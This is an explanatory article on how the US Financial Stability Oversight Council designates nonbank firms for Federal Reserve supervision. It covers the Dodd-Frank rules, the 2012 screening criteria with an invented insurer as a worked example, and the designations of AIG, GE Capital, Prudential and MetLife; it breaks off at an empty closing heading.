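# Designating systemically important firms: the record of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council and what it suggests for AI developers

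## The 2008 crisis and the power Congress created in 2010

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a committee of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress created it in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, its main response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Council's strongest tool is designation, a vote that places a specific nonbank company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because the Council judges that the company could threaten the whole financial system. People in finance call such a company a "systemically important financial institution" (SIFI), though the statute does not use the term. The Council has designated four companies, and none of them is still under designation.

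Singling out firms for extra supervision, whether they are insurers or AI developers, requires deciding who chooses them, on what evidence, and how a chosen firm can be released. Congress settled these questions for finance in some detail in 2010, with the 2008 crisis in mind.

### Trouble outside the banks

Federal regulators have long held US banks to prudential standards, which are rules on capital, cash and risk-taking meant to keep a firm from failing. Before 2008 they had no comparable standards for other large financial firms. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks, which trade and underwrite securities and fund themselves largely by borrowing in the markets. American International Group (AIG) was an insurer. Distress at firms like these deepened the crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

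The government dealt with the troubled firms one at a time and without a settled policy. It arranged a rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in early September, let Lehman go bankrupt a week or so later, and then rescued AIG almost immediately. The official inquiry into the crisis concluded in its majority report that this inconsistency had increased uncertainty, as PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported.

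AIG's case best explains the law that followed. Its core business was ordinary insurance, but a unit called AIG Financial Products also sold credit default swaps. The seller of such a swap collects a fee and promises to pay if a given debt goes bad, much like an insurer. By 2005 some AIG executives were worried about how much of the debt behind these contracts was subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. The unit sold another $36 billion of swaps that year anyway, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), which draws on the inquiry's findings. Between September 2005 and July 2006 it completed 37 more deals, one of them on a bundle of debt that was 93 percent subprime.

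Demands for cash brought AIG down well before most of the insured debts had defaulted. Under many of its contracts, AIG had to hand over collateral whenever the market value of the insured securities fell. In July 2007 the investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion, and further demands followed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on AIG lists other problems the firm had by August 2008: losses from lending out its securities, large obligations falling due soon, few standby credit lines, and clauses that would force it to post still more collateral if the rating agencies downgraded it. The agencies were already warning that they might do so.

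In September 2008 the Federal Reserve provided AIG with cash and took a stake of about 80 percent for the taxpayer. Federal commitments to AIG came to more than $180 billion over 2008 and 2009, by Hester Peirce's count in a paper for the Mercatus Center. Peirce writes that the money kept AIG out of bankruptcy, but she attributes the view that it also averted a worse crisis to "some observers". That view can't be tested directly.

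The inquiry's majority was more confident about how AIG had been able to sell so much protection. No regulator had required it to set aside capital against that protection. According to Insurance Journal's (2011) summary of the findings, state insurance regulators had no power over the swaps because Congress had deregulated such derivatives, and the federal supervisor AIG had chosen, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was weak. Four of the inquiry's ten members declined to join the majority report, so its emphasis on deregulation did not have the whole inquiry's support. The gap in supervision is harder to dispute, because a single insurer had made promises to much of Wall Street and no agency had both the authority and the capacity to judge whether it could keep them.

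Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner published a reform plan in the summer of 2009, and both chambers of Congress used it as a template, according to the Congressional Research Service. The final text passed nearly along party lines, by 237 to 192 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate, according to the service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010). President Obama signed the Act on 21 July 2010. Its official title includes "to end 'too big to fail'" among its aims.

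Congress extended bank-style rules only to the nonbanks that the new Council picked out, rather than to every nonbank above a certain size or every firm in certain lines of business. The Congressional Research Service describes this approach as a compromise.

### Who sits on the Council, and how it votes

The Council has fifteen members, ten of them with a vote. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, where the Act's provisions on the Council now sit, lists the voters:

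- the Treasury Secretary, who chairs;
- the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration;
- the heads of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission;
- the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency;
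- an independent member with insurance expertise, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for six years.

Five others advise the Council but cannot vote: the directors of the Treasury's Office of Financial Research and Federal Insurance Office, and one state official each for insurance, banking and securities. The states therefore had no vote on the Council, although they do most of the regulating of US insurers and three of the four firms it went on to designate were insurers.

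Most Council decisions need a simple majority, but a designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then in office, including the Treasury Secretary. With all ten seats filled, that means seven votes, so any four members can block a designation, and the Secretary can block one alone. Vacancies lower the number of votes needed, so with eight members in office it takes six. An acting agency head votes like a permanent one. Members cannot delegate the decision to staff.

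Each agency head also votes as an individual. The SEC, for instance, normally acts by majority vote of a commission with members from both parties, but its chair alone decides how to vote on the Council. Whoever controls a handful of appointments therefore controls the Council, and the Council's chair in practice sets its agenda.

### Which firms are eligible

Congress limited the power to nonbank financial companies. Large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) need no designation because the stricter federal standards apply to them automatically once their assets reach a threshold. The original Act set that threshold at $50 billion, and a 2018 amendment raised it to $250 billion.

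To count as a nonbank financial company, a firm must be "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. The Act sets one of its few numerical thresholds here, requiring that at least 85 percent of the annual gross revenues or of the assets of the firm and its subsidiaries be financial in nature. Under the Federal Reserve's implementing rule, a firm meets the test if it reached that threshold in either of its last two financial years, so a single year below it does not rule the firm out.

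A manufacturing group that earns 40 percent of its revenue from a lending arm, and holds 60 percent of its assets there, is not eligible for designation. The lending arm may well be, if it is a separate company, which is how the Council could designate GE Capital but not its industrial parent, General Electric. Congress also excluded stock exchanges, clearing houses, swap trading platforms and the Farm Credit System, most of which have their own regulators.

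A separate clause lets the Council, by the same two-thirds vote, place a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision if the company has organised itself to evade the law. The Federal Reserve may then require the company to move those activities into an intermediate holding company, but it has no authority over the rest of the business.

### Two grounds for designation

Section 113 allows the Council to designate a firm on either of two grounds. The Council must determine that "material financial distress" at the firm "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States", or that the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of the firm's activities could pose such a threat.

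On the distress ground, the Council can start by supposing that the firm is in serious trouble and ask how far the damage would spread. The activities ground requires no such supposition: a perfectly healthy firm could qualify because of what it does or how much of a market it holds. (It is still a ground for acting against one firm. Regulating a risky practice wherever it occurs is a different approach, and the choice between the two later split the Council along party lines.)

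Congress used the word "could", which sets a low bar, but it used "would" in the clause on evasion. The Act does not define "material financial distress" or "threat to the financial stability of the United States" in its definitions section. The Council has had to define both terms in its own published guidance, and it has revised those definitions more than once.

Before it designates a US firm, the Council must consider eleven factors:

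- leverage, meaning how heavily the firm relies on borrowed money;
- exposures that do not show on its balance sheet;
- its dealings with other significant nonbanks and bank holding companies;
- its importance as a lender to households, businesses and state and local governments, and as a source of ready money for the financial system;
- its importance as a lender to low-income, minority or underserved communities, and what its failure would do to credit there;
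- how far it manages assets for other people instead of owning them, and how widely the ownership is spread;
- the size, concentration, connections and other features of its activities, in the same words as the activities ground;
- how heavily other regulators already supervise it;
- the amount and nature of its financial assets;
- the amount and types of its liabilities, including any reliance on short-term funding;
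- "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate".

Several of the factors the Council considers when designating a firm reflect AIG's history, especially off-balance-sheet exposures, ties to other large firms and short-term funding. The factors for a foreign firm are much the same, except that the Council looks at the firm's US business and considers how well its home country supervises it.

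Congress attached no weights or numbers to the factors, so two reasonable members could apply the same list and disagree about the same company. The Council tried to reduce such disagreement in 2012 by publishing numerical criteria for a first screening. The list does not include the cost of designation to the firm and its customers, or a direct estimate of how likely the firm is to fail, although leverage and short-term funding bear on that likelihood. The open-ended last item could perhaps cover both, depending on how broadly one reads "risk-related", and the insurer MetLife later based part of its lawsuit on the broad reading.

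### The firm's rights

When the Council proposes to designate a firm, it must send the firm written notice explaining the basis for the proposal. It must also consult the firm's main regulator, if there is one, before making a final decision. The firm has 30 days from the notice to ask for a hearing, and the Council must hold one within 30 days of the request. Hearings are on paper unless the Council allows oral argument. The Council must then issue a final decision, with written reasons, within 60 days. The process takes at most about four months from notice to decision, but the study before the notice has no deadline and in practice took much longer.

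In an emergency, the Council can skip these steps by the same two-thirds vote, with the Secretary's consent. It must tell the firm within 24 hours, and the firm can then contest that decision on a shorter timetable.

The Council must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year and withdraw it if it finds that the firm no longer meets the statutory standard. That finding requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the Secretary, so a designation can remain in place without majority support. The Congressional Research Service says the yearly review gives firms a reason to shrink or simplify, but also lets new officials undo their predecessors' work when nothing about the firm has changed.

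The firm can also sue within 30 days of receiving the final decision, in federal court either where it has its home office or in Washington, DC. The court may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and it must either dismiss the case or order the Council to rescind the designation.

### What "arbitrary and capricious" means

US courts use the "arbitrary and capricious" standard as a fairly modest check on the reasoning of federal agencies of every kind, mostly under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency can fail it without having acted from whim or malice. The judge reads the agency's stated reasons alongside the evidence it had, and asks whether the agency considered what Congress required it to consider and whether its explanation connects the facts to the result. The judge does not decide whether the firm is dangerous or whether a different policy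 would have been wiser, and disregards reasons that the agency's lawyers think up later for the lawsuit.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court reviewed federal safety regulators' decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The regulators had reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that drivers could detach, which might save few lives. The Court held that the regulators had to reconsider, because if detachable belts were the problem, they should at least have considered requiring airbags, and they had not. It did not hold that the rule was a good one.

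An agency can therefore win with a policy the judge dislikes, if it has considered the problem carefully. It tends to lose when it ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, relies on something Congress did not want it to weigh, or abandons an earlier position without admitting it. An agency that loses can often try again, and may reach the same result with better reasons.

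The Council's defence of a designation therefore depends mostly on its written explanation, and a designated firm can hold the Council to any test it has published for itself. The standard of review favours the government in principle, but MetLife sued in 2015 and won the following year.

### What follows designation

Designation hands the firm over to the Federal Reserve, with which it must register within 180 days. From then on the Council does not supervise it. The rules come from section 165 of the Act, also in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, under which the Federal Reserve must write standards stricter than those for firms that pose less risk. Five kinds are compulsory:

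- capital requirements and leverage limits, so that the owners' money absorbs losses before creditors lose anything;
- liquidity requirements, so that the firm holds enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly, to meet sudden demands of the sort that sank AIG;
- rules for managing risk across the whole firm;
- a resolution plan, often called a living will, for winding the firm up quickly and in good order;
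- concentration limits, which in general bar the firm from having more than 25 percent of its capital at stake with any one unrelated company.

The Federal Reserve may add other requirements, such as caps on short-term debt or wider public disclosure. It must also run yearly stress tests, which estimate whether a designated firm has enough capital to get through a severe downturn. A firm with publicly traded shares must set up a board risk committee within a year, with at least one experienced risk manager as a member.

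The living will requirement carries the strongest penalties. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly find a firm's plan not credible, the firm must submit a better one. If it doesn't, the two agencies can tighten its capital rules or restrict its growth. After two more years without an adequate plan, they can order it to sell parts of its business.

Congress evidently expected bank rules to fit some of these firms badly. It told the Federal Reserve to adapt the standards to a company's main line of business, and to use equally strict controls in place of capital rules where those rules don't make sense, as may happen with a firm that mostly manages other people's money. It also asked the Federal Reserve to prevent, as far as possible, small changes in a firm's circumstances from abruptly changing its requirements.

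Very little of this took effect for the firms that the Council designated. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve struggled to adapt rules written for banks and never finalised the stricter standards for designated nonbanks, so it could not clearly explain their benefits. GE Capital was a partial exception, because the Federal Reserve issued a tailored order for it in July 2015, but its designation ended within a year. The insurers were designated and supervised but were never subject to final standards.

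### Short of designation

Most of the Council's work under section 112 is monitoring and advising. It tracks markets, looks for gaps in regulation, gives the agencies a place to share information and settle disputes over jurisdiction, and reports to Congress every year. Each voting member must either sign a statement that the government and the private sector are taking all reasonable steps to keep the financial system stable or say what more they should do.

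The Council can also, through the Office of Financial Research, require reports from any nonbank financial company, designated or not, to assess whether the company or its market poses a threat to financial stability. It must use existing data where it can and keep what it receives confidential. If it still can't tell whether a US firm poses a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the firm solely to decide whether it should be supervised. Both the Council and the Office have small staffs. In fiscal year 2024 the Council had 36 full-time employees and a budget of $11 million, and the Office had 162 and $119 million. Fees on the largest bank holding companies and any designated firms fund both.

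The Council cannot write rules for a risky product or practice. It can designate firms, and it has used a parallel power over payment and clearing systems on eight of them. Its 2026 proposal for new guidance, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, describes its discretion over how to respond to threats as "broad", but its many other options are mainly recommendations. The Council can urge an agency to regulate an activity, or urge Congress to act where no agency has the authority, and either may decline. In its first 15 years it used the formal procedure for recommendations to agencies once, in 2012, on money market funds. The SEC's chair had reportedly asked the Council to do so because a majority of her fellow commissioners would not vote for reform. The SEC later changed its rules.

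## The 2012 criteria and the four firms designated, 2012 to 2014

Congress gave the Council eleven factors to consider but no way of weighing them, so the Council had to explain how it would use them before it designated any firm. That took eighteen months and three rounds of public comment. The last round, on a draft of October 2011, drew 41 letters, including twelve from the insurance industry and eight from asset managers. Insurers wrote that they borrowed little and that customers could easily replace their products. Asset managers wrote that firms like theirs were unlikely to threaten the financial system. The Council declined to exempt any industry, and on 3 April 2012 it adopted a procedural rule and interpretive guidance on how it would judge firms. Timothy Geithner, its chairman, wanted the first designations that year, according to the U.S. Treasury, but the Council did not make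 them until July 2013.

### What the Council would look for

In the guidance, the Financial Stability Oversight Council defined a threat to US financial stability as an impairment of financial intermediation or of financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". Financial intermediation means moving money from savers to borrowers, as banks, insurers and bond markets do. Heavy losses for a firm's own shareholders and lenders do not meet this definition unless lending or trading also breaks down badly enough to hurt people who never dealt with the firm. Some commenters asked for numbers, and two asked the Council to set a high bar. The Council kept its wording, so "significant damage" remained a matter of judgement.

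The Council took material financial distress to mean that a firm is in imminent danger of insolvency or default. It would assess the effects of that distress during a period of general financial stress and a weak economy. This assumption matters because a large insurer that fails in a calm year can probably find buyers for its bonds, and its customers can probably move to healthy rivals. In conditions like those of autumn 2008, the insurer might not find buyers and its customers might not be able to move.

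The guidance names three channels through which one firm's trouble is most likely to reach others:

- exposure, where the firm's lenders, trading partners or customers lose enough to get into difficulty themselves;
- asset liquidation, where the firm sells its holdings in a hurry, prices fall, and other owners of the same assets suffer losses or lose their funding;
- critical function or service, where the firm stops doing something that others rely on and nobody can quickly replace it.

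The Council added that a firm would be more dangerous if it was complex, opaque or hard to wind up in bankruptcy. It also reserved the right to consider other channels.

To organise the evidence, the Council sorted the statutory factors into six categories. Three concern the impact a firm's distress would have on the economy, and three concern the firm's vulnerability to distress.

| Category | Concerns | What the Council would examine |
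|---|---|---|
| Size | Impact | Assets, liabilities, insurance premiums, loans made |
| Interconnectedness | Impact | What other firms stand to lose, compared with their own capital |
| Substitutability | Impact | Market share, and whether rivals could take over at a similar price and volume |
| Leverage | Vulnerability | Assets, debt and derivatives relative to equity |
| Liquidity risk and maturity mismatch | Vulnerability | Short-term debt, and cash on hand against sudden demands for it |
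| Existing regulatory scrutiny | Vulnerability | Whether anyone supervises the whole group, and with what powers |

The statute's distress ground lets the Council assume that a firm is already in trouble, so it is not obvious why the Council also needs the vulnerability categories, which cover how prone the firm is to trouble. The guidance gives a partial explanation, that leverage also makes a failure worse because lenders have more at stake and the firm has more to sell. But a reader could also take the text as a promise to assess a firm's vulnerability before designating it, and MetLife later persuaded a federal judge to read it that way.

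Several commenters wanted the Council to compare the costs and benefits of designation with those of its other tools, firm by firm. The Council refused, because cost was not among the statutory factors.

### Stage 1, with a worked example

The Council planned to work in three stages, looking at fewer firms each time and using more information about each. Stage 1 was simple arithmetic on data that the public or the regulators already had. A firm moved on to Stage 2 if it had $50 billion in total consolidated assets and also met at least one of five other thresholds:

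- $30 billion of credit default swaps written on the firm's own debt, a sign that many institutions have money riding on its survival;
- $3.5 billion of derivative liabilities, meaning what the firm would owe on derivative contracts that have moved against it;
- $20 billion of total debt, counted broadly to include repurchase agreements and securities lending;
- assets worth 15 times equity;
- debt due within twelve months worth 10 percent of assets.

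The $50 billion figure matched the one Congress had set for bank holding companies. For the last two measures, the Council left out an insurer's "separate accounts", which are pools of assets held for particular customers that the insurer's general creditors cannot claim.

The Council tested several thresholds against the financial crisis. The debt threshold would have covered Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide, and the leverage threshold would have covered those three and the lender IndyMac. Some commenters thought this justification too weak. It is limited, because the Council already knew which firms had failed when it set the thresholds.

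Calder Life, an invented insurer, has $5 billion in equity and $90 billion in assets, of which $30 billion is in separate accounts. It has $16 billion in debt, including $7 billion due within a year.

| Measure | Threshold | Calder Life | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $50 billion | $90 billion | Yes |
| Credit default swaps on its debt | $30 billion | $12 billion | No |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion | No |
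| Total debt | $20 billion | $16 billion | No |
| Assets to equity | 15 to 1 | 60 ÷ 5 = 12 to 1 | No |
| Short-term debt to assets | 10 percent | 7 ÷ 60 = 11.7 percent | Yes |

Calder goes on to Stage 2 only because of its short-term debt ratio. Excluding its separate accounts lowers its leverage, which would otherwise be 18 to 1 (90 divided by 5), but raises its short-term debt ratio, which would otherwise be 7.8 percent. If Calder replaced $1.5 billion of its short-term borrowing with five-year bonds, that ratio would fall to 9.2 percent, and Calder would drop out at the next quarterly screening with its total debt unchanged. The change would make Calder less likely to run out of cash, which is part of what the Council wanted, even though it looks like gaming the threshold.

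Some commenters wanted the Council to require a firm to meet two of the five further thresholds, and others wanted it to adjust the thresholds for each industry. The Council rejected both ideas, along with a weighted score, because firms could calculate simple uniform measures for themselves. It also decided against raising the dollar amounts automatically with inflation, and said it would review them at least every five years.

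The thresholds gave firms less certainty than they seemed to. The Council could review any firm for any reason, even one that did not meet them, and it admitted that they might suit hedge funds, private equity firms and asset managers poorly. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FSOC Poised to Begin Nonbank SIFI Designations Following Release of Final Rule* (2012) called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

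### Stages 2 and 3

In Stage 2, the Council studied each remaining firm using the six categories, again relying mostly on information that it or other regulators already had. A firm could volunteer material, but the rule did not require the Council to tell a firm that it was under review.

Stage 3 began with a written notice to the firm, which then had at least 30 days to respond. The Office of Financial Research could now ask for confidential details such as funding plans, trading positions and possible sales of businesses. Some commenters wanted the notice to explain why the Council was interested in the firm, but the Council thought that premature. After telling the firm that the evidence was complete, the Council had 180 days to propose a designation or start again with a new notice.

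A firm therefore first saw the Council's reasoning in the proposed designation, after two-thirds of the members had already voted for the proposal. The Council also kept firms' names secret until a final decision. Secrecy protected firms from nervous customers and lenders, but it also kept them from knowing which of their activities had caused concern.

### AIG and GE Capital, July 2013

The Council declared its evidence on a first group of firms complete on 24 May 2013, in its *Resolution Approving the Completion of the Evidentiary Record* (2013). On 3 June it voted to propose designating three of them. It did not name the three, but AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial each confirmed that it was one of them, according to JD Supra. AIG and GE Capital did not ask for a hearing, and the Council made both designations final on 8 July.

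AIG had about $549 billion in assets at the end of 2012. All the Council's members voted to designate it, according to the *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2013). In its published reasons, the Council relied on the distress ground, and mainly on the exposure and asset liquidation channels (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2013). Martin Gruenberg, who voted as head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, later said the "core basis" was AIG's large volume of liabilities that customers could withdraw at will (Banking and Finance Law Daily, 2017). If many policyholders cashed in at once, AIG would have to sell bonds quickly to pay them, which was a different danger from the collateral demands of 2008.

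The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the new criteria worked, because AIG was an easy case. The government had rescued it less than five years earlier, and it did not contest the decision. The Federal Reserve already supervised the whole group because AIG owned a savings institution, so ThinkAdvisor's *AIG officially federally regulated* (2013) called the designation "in some ways a formality".

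GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, had roughly $540 billion in assets at the end of 2012. It leased equipment, issued credit cards, and lent to companies, car buyers and property investors. Its outstanding loans and leases came to $277 billion, by GE's figures. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Council was mainly worried that GE Capital relied on short-term wholesale funding and was a leader in several funding markets. Wholesale funding is money borrowed from professional investors, who can refuse to lend again when a loan falls due. A firm that loses it has to sell assets or stop making loans, so all three channels were relevant. The Council voted nine to none to designate GE Capital, and the chair of the SEC, Mary Jo White, recused herself.

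### Prudential, September 2013

Prudential had about $709 billion in assets at the end of 2012. It asked for a hearing, lost, and became the third designated firm on 19 September 2013. The Council relied on the distress ground and mainly on exposure and asset liquidation, much as it had with AIG.

This time seven members voted in favour and two against, with White again recused. A recused member still counts as a serving member, so the Council needed seven votes out of ten, and one fewer vote in favour would have blocked Prudential's designation.

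Edward DeMarco, the acting head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and Roy Woodall, a former Kentucky insurance commissioner who held the Council's insurance seat, voted against. Insurance Journal described Woodall as the only voting member with experience in insurance. He had voted to designate AIG, so he did not object to designating insurers in principle.

Woodall objected mainly that the Prudential decision rested on an unrealistic scenario, in which Prudential's insurance companies all failed at about the same time and a mass of policyholders rushed to withdraw. He argued that insurers do not fail like that, because many policies have no cash value, customers who surrender a policy often pay a penalty and lose cover they may not be able to replace, and state regulators can step in early and stop withdrawals. John Huff, Missouri's insurance director, had no vote but also wrote a dissent.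 Both dissents appear in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-58*.

The Council had to show only that a firm's distress "could" threaten the system, not that a run was likely. But this scenario had to be possible, and the members disagreed about whether it was. The member who knew the industry best thought it was not. The Council could reply that insurance specialists had not foreseen AIG's collapse either, although that collapse began outside AIG's ordinary insurance business.

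### MetLife, December 2014

MetLife was the largest of the four, with $909 billion in assets in September 2014 and about 100 million customers in some 50 countries. The Federal Reserve had supervised the whole group from 2001 until early 2013, while MetLife was a bank holding company. After that, state regulators still supervised its US insurance companies, but no agency supervised the group as a whole. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was considering the company for designation.

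According to the published reasons of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014), its staff met MetLife's representatives twelve times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council proposed designation on 4 September 2014, heard MetLife in person on 3 November and voted on 18 December, seventeen months after the first notice.

Excluding separate accounts, MetLife had about $589 billion in assets and $71 billion in equity that September, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1, far below the Stage 1 leverage threshold. The Council nevertheless called its leverage "among the highest of its peers", comparing it with other insurers. MetLife easily met other thresholds, with $5 billion of derivative liabilities and more than $50 billion of ordinary debt and securities lending combined.

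#### Who would lose money

The Council listed MetLife's main links to financial markets, which included:

- $52 billion of funding agreements and similar obligations, through which MetLife in effect borrows from investors;
- $30 billion of securities lending;
- $16 billion of long-term debt;
- $16 billion of credit lines and other committed facilities;
- $5 billion of derivative liabilities.

These are gross figures, and some greatly overstate what anyone would lose. In securities lending, for example, MetLife lends a bond and takes cash worth slightly more than the bond. If MetLife failed, the borrower would lose its claim to the cash but would still have the bond. The Council acknowledged that it had not allowed for collateral or for recoveries after a failure, but argued that gross figures were useful for comparing firms and that the exposures remained substantial after such adjustments.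 Its public document doesn't give the adjusted totals, and the longer version sent to MetLife contained confidential data, so outsiders could not check the second claim.

Its most concrete example concerned money market funds, which investors treat almost like bank accounts because the funds try to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. At the start of 2013 these funds held more than half of one type of short-term paper that MetLife issued. As many as 65 of them could have fallen below a dollar a share if MetLife had defaulted on its funding agreement–backed securities. In the 2008 crisis, one such fall had helped to set off a wider run. (The SEC had since tightened its rules for these funds, in July 2014.)

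Policyholders were also exposed. When an insurer fails, state guaranty associations cover some of its policyholders' losses with money collected from the surviving insurers. In 2012 the associations together could raise at most $2.9 billion a year for life insurance and $3.4 billion for annuities. The Council doubted that this would be enough if a company of MetLife's size failed.

#### What MetLife might have to sell

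The Council saw two ways MetLife could run short of cash. Professional investors might refuse to renew about $35 billion of notes and commercial paper, or they might return early the securities they had borrowed from MetLife and ask for their cash back. Borrowers could return $8 billion of those securities within one business day. MetLife had invested much of the cash in assets that could be harder to sell than the securities it had lent.

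Ordinary customers could also demand cash from MetLife. The general accounts of its US insurance companies carried $308 billion of liabilities, and customers could withdraw about $49 billion of that with little or no penalty. MetLife could sell bonds to meet heavy withdrawals, but its US corporate bond holdings equalled more than four days of trading in that entire market, and its asset-backed securities equalled more than twelve days of trading in theirs.

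How alarming those figures are depends on how quickly MetLife would have to sell assets. Its insurance companies had the right to delay many payouts for up to six months, and state regulators could freeze withdrawals altogether. The Council conceded that delays could spread sales over much more than a week, but argued that delaying payouts would signal weakness, which might frighten the company's other creditors and the customers of similar insurers. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about how people would behave, and the public document contains no estimate of how many would withdraw or how far prices would fall.

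MetLife's record in the crisis was ambiguous. Its bank borrowed from one emergency Federal Reserve programme 19 times, for a total of $18.9 billion, and the group used two other federal programmes. But the group also raised money from private investors during the same period.

The Council put little weight on the third channel. MetLife collected about 15 percent of US life and health insurance premiums, but most of its markets were competitive and other firms could probably have taken over its customers. At worst, its withdrawal might have added to the damage from the other two channels.

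The Council also stressed that it had not decided that MetLife was in trouble or likely to be. It said it had considered a range of outcomes of varying likelihood, and that distress at MetLife might do no wider harm in some of them but could do serious harm in others.

#### The vote

The Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, according to the R Street Institute's *Big SIFI news*. Woodall again dissented. MetLife counted two dissenters in its later court brief because it included Adam Hamm, North Dakota's insurance commissioner and a nonvoting member of the Council. Benjamin Lawsky, whose New York agency regulated MetLife's largest insurance company, also wrote against the decision.

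According to MetLife, Woodall faulted the Council for declining to take an activities-based approach to the company's capital markets business. The reasoning is that if securities lending and funding agreements are dangerous, they are dangerous at any insurer, so regulators should deal with them everywhere. One possible reply is that, by the Council's figures, MetLife issued about 75 percent of the notes backed by funding agreements that US life insurers sold in the first half of 2013. When one firm accounts for most of an activity, regulating the activity is much the same as regulating the firm. That reply is weaker for the rest of MetLife's business.

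MetLife also told the Council at its hearing that it had hired a firm to assess the effects of designation and to look at ways to break up MetLife if the Council designated it. The Council did not consider those effects, in line with its 2012 position on cost. It also did not know exactly what rules MetLife would face, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written them. On the day of the vote, President Obama signed a law that let the Federal Reserve apply insurance-based capital standards to insurers. MetLife sued the following month.

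| Firm | Final decision | Assets | Main channels | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | $549 billion | Exposure, asset liquidation | Unanimous |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | about $540 billion | Exposure, asset liquidation, with some concern about services | 9 to 0, one recused |
| Prudential | September 2013 | $709 billion | Exposure, asset liquidation | 7 to 2, one recused |
| MetLife | December 2014 | $909 billion | Exposure, asset liquidation | 9 to 1 |

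The asset figures are for the end of 2012, except MetLife's, which are for September 2014.

### Why no asset manager joined them

When the Council adopted the guidance in 2012, it said it was already studying whether asset managers posed any threat and whether Federal Reserve supervision or some other regulation would be the better answer. It also said it might add together separate funds run by one manager, particularly if they held nearly identical investments.

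*Asset Management and Financial Stability*, a study published by the Office of Financial Research in September 2013, described how funds could spread trouble when many of them buy the same assets, when investors withdraw their money as prices fall, and when some funds borrow to invest. Fund companies attacked the study's data and complained that it treated managers as if they owned their clients' money. Press reports that autumn named BlackRock and Fidelity, two of the largest managers, as firms under review.

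In July 2014 the Council told its staff to concentrate on products and activities across the asset management industry instead. In December, the month it designated MetLife, it asked for public comment on how funds meet withdrawals, how much they borrow, their operational risks, and what happens when a manager or fund closes. It never designated an asset manager.

The Council did not explain the change in much detail, but the law provides most of a reason. An asset manager has a small balance sheet because the assets belong to the funds and their investors. If the manager goes bankrupt, the funds still own their investments and can hire another manager. The distress ground therefore fits asset managers badly. The danger comes from investors withdrawing in large numbers, which they can do even when the manager is healthy. Extra capital at the manager would do little about that, since the losses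 fall on the investors. MetLife, by contrast, would have had to pay its customers and creditors what it owed them from its own assets.

There were also practical reasons not to designate the asset managers. The SEC already had authority over funds and was preparing rules on how they manage withdrawals and derivatives. Designating two managers would have left the same risk in every competing fund, and clients could have moved their money to those funds to avoid any extra cost. The industry also lobbied hard, and it is difficult to say how much that affected the decision.

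This makes Woodall's dissent harder to answer. Within a single year, the Council judged it best to address one industry through its activities and to designate a company in another. The difference in who bears the losses justifies much of this, but it does not explain why the Council showed so little interest in rules for insurers' securities lending before it turned to MetLife.

### The auditors and the 2015 procedures

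The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Council twice in this period. In September 2012, before any firm had been through the process, it reported that the Council kept too few records of its closed meetings. The GAO also wanted a systematic way of measuring how designation affected the designated firms and the wider economy.

In a report on the designation process published in November 2014, a month before the MetLife vote, GAO found that the Council did not reliably track basic information about its reviews, such as when firms entered each stage and which staff worked on them. GAO also found that the Council's public explanations did not always give enough detail for outsiders to follow its reasoning.

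GAO's more fundamental criticism was that the Council had evaluated firms only on the distress ground, not the activities ground, so it might have missed firms whose ordinary business was dangerous even while they were healthy. GAO recommended that the Council set up procedures for considering both. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had predicted that the two grounds would often lead to the same result. That may be right for an insurer with a large balance sheet, but it is less convincing for an asset manager, where investors' withdrawals matter more than the firm's solvency.

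The Council adopted new procedures in February 2015. It would tell a firm when an active Stage 2 review began, and let the firm meet staff and submit information at that point. It would also publish more about how it calculated the Stage 1 thresholds and how many firms were under review. Designated firms could now meet staff before their annual review, receive an explanation if they contested their designation and lost, and have an oral hearing once every five years.

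These changes answered much of the criticism about openness, and they dealt with the worst feature of the 2012 process, in which a firm could pass through a whole stage without knowing it. They did not address the questions that had divided the members over Prudential and MetLife. The Council still did not promise to estimate how likely a firm was to fail or to weigh the cost of designating it. The changes also came too late for MetLife, which had sued in January.

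### Eight designations that lasted

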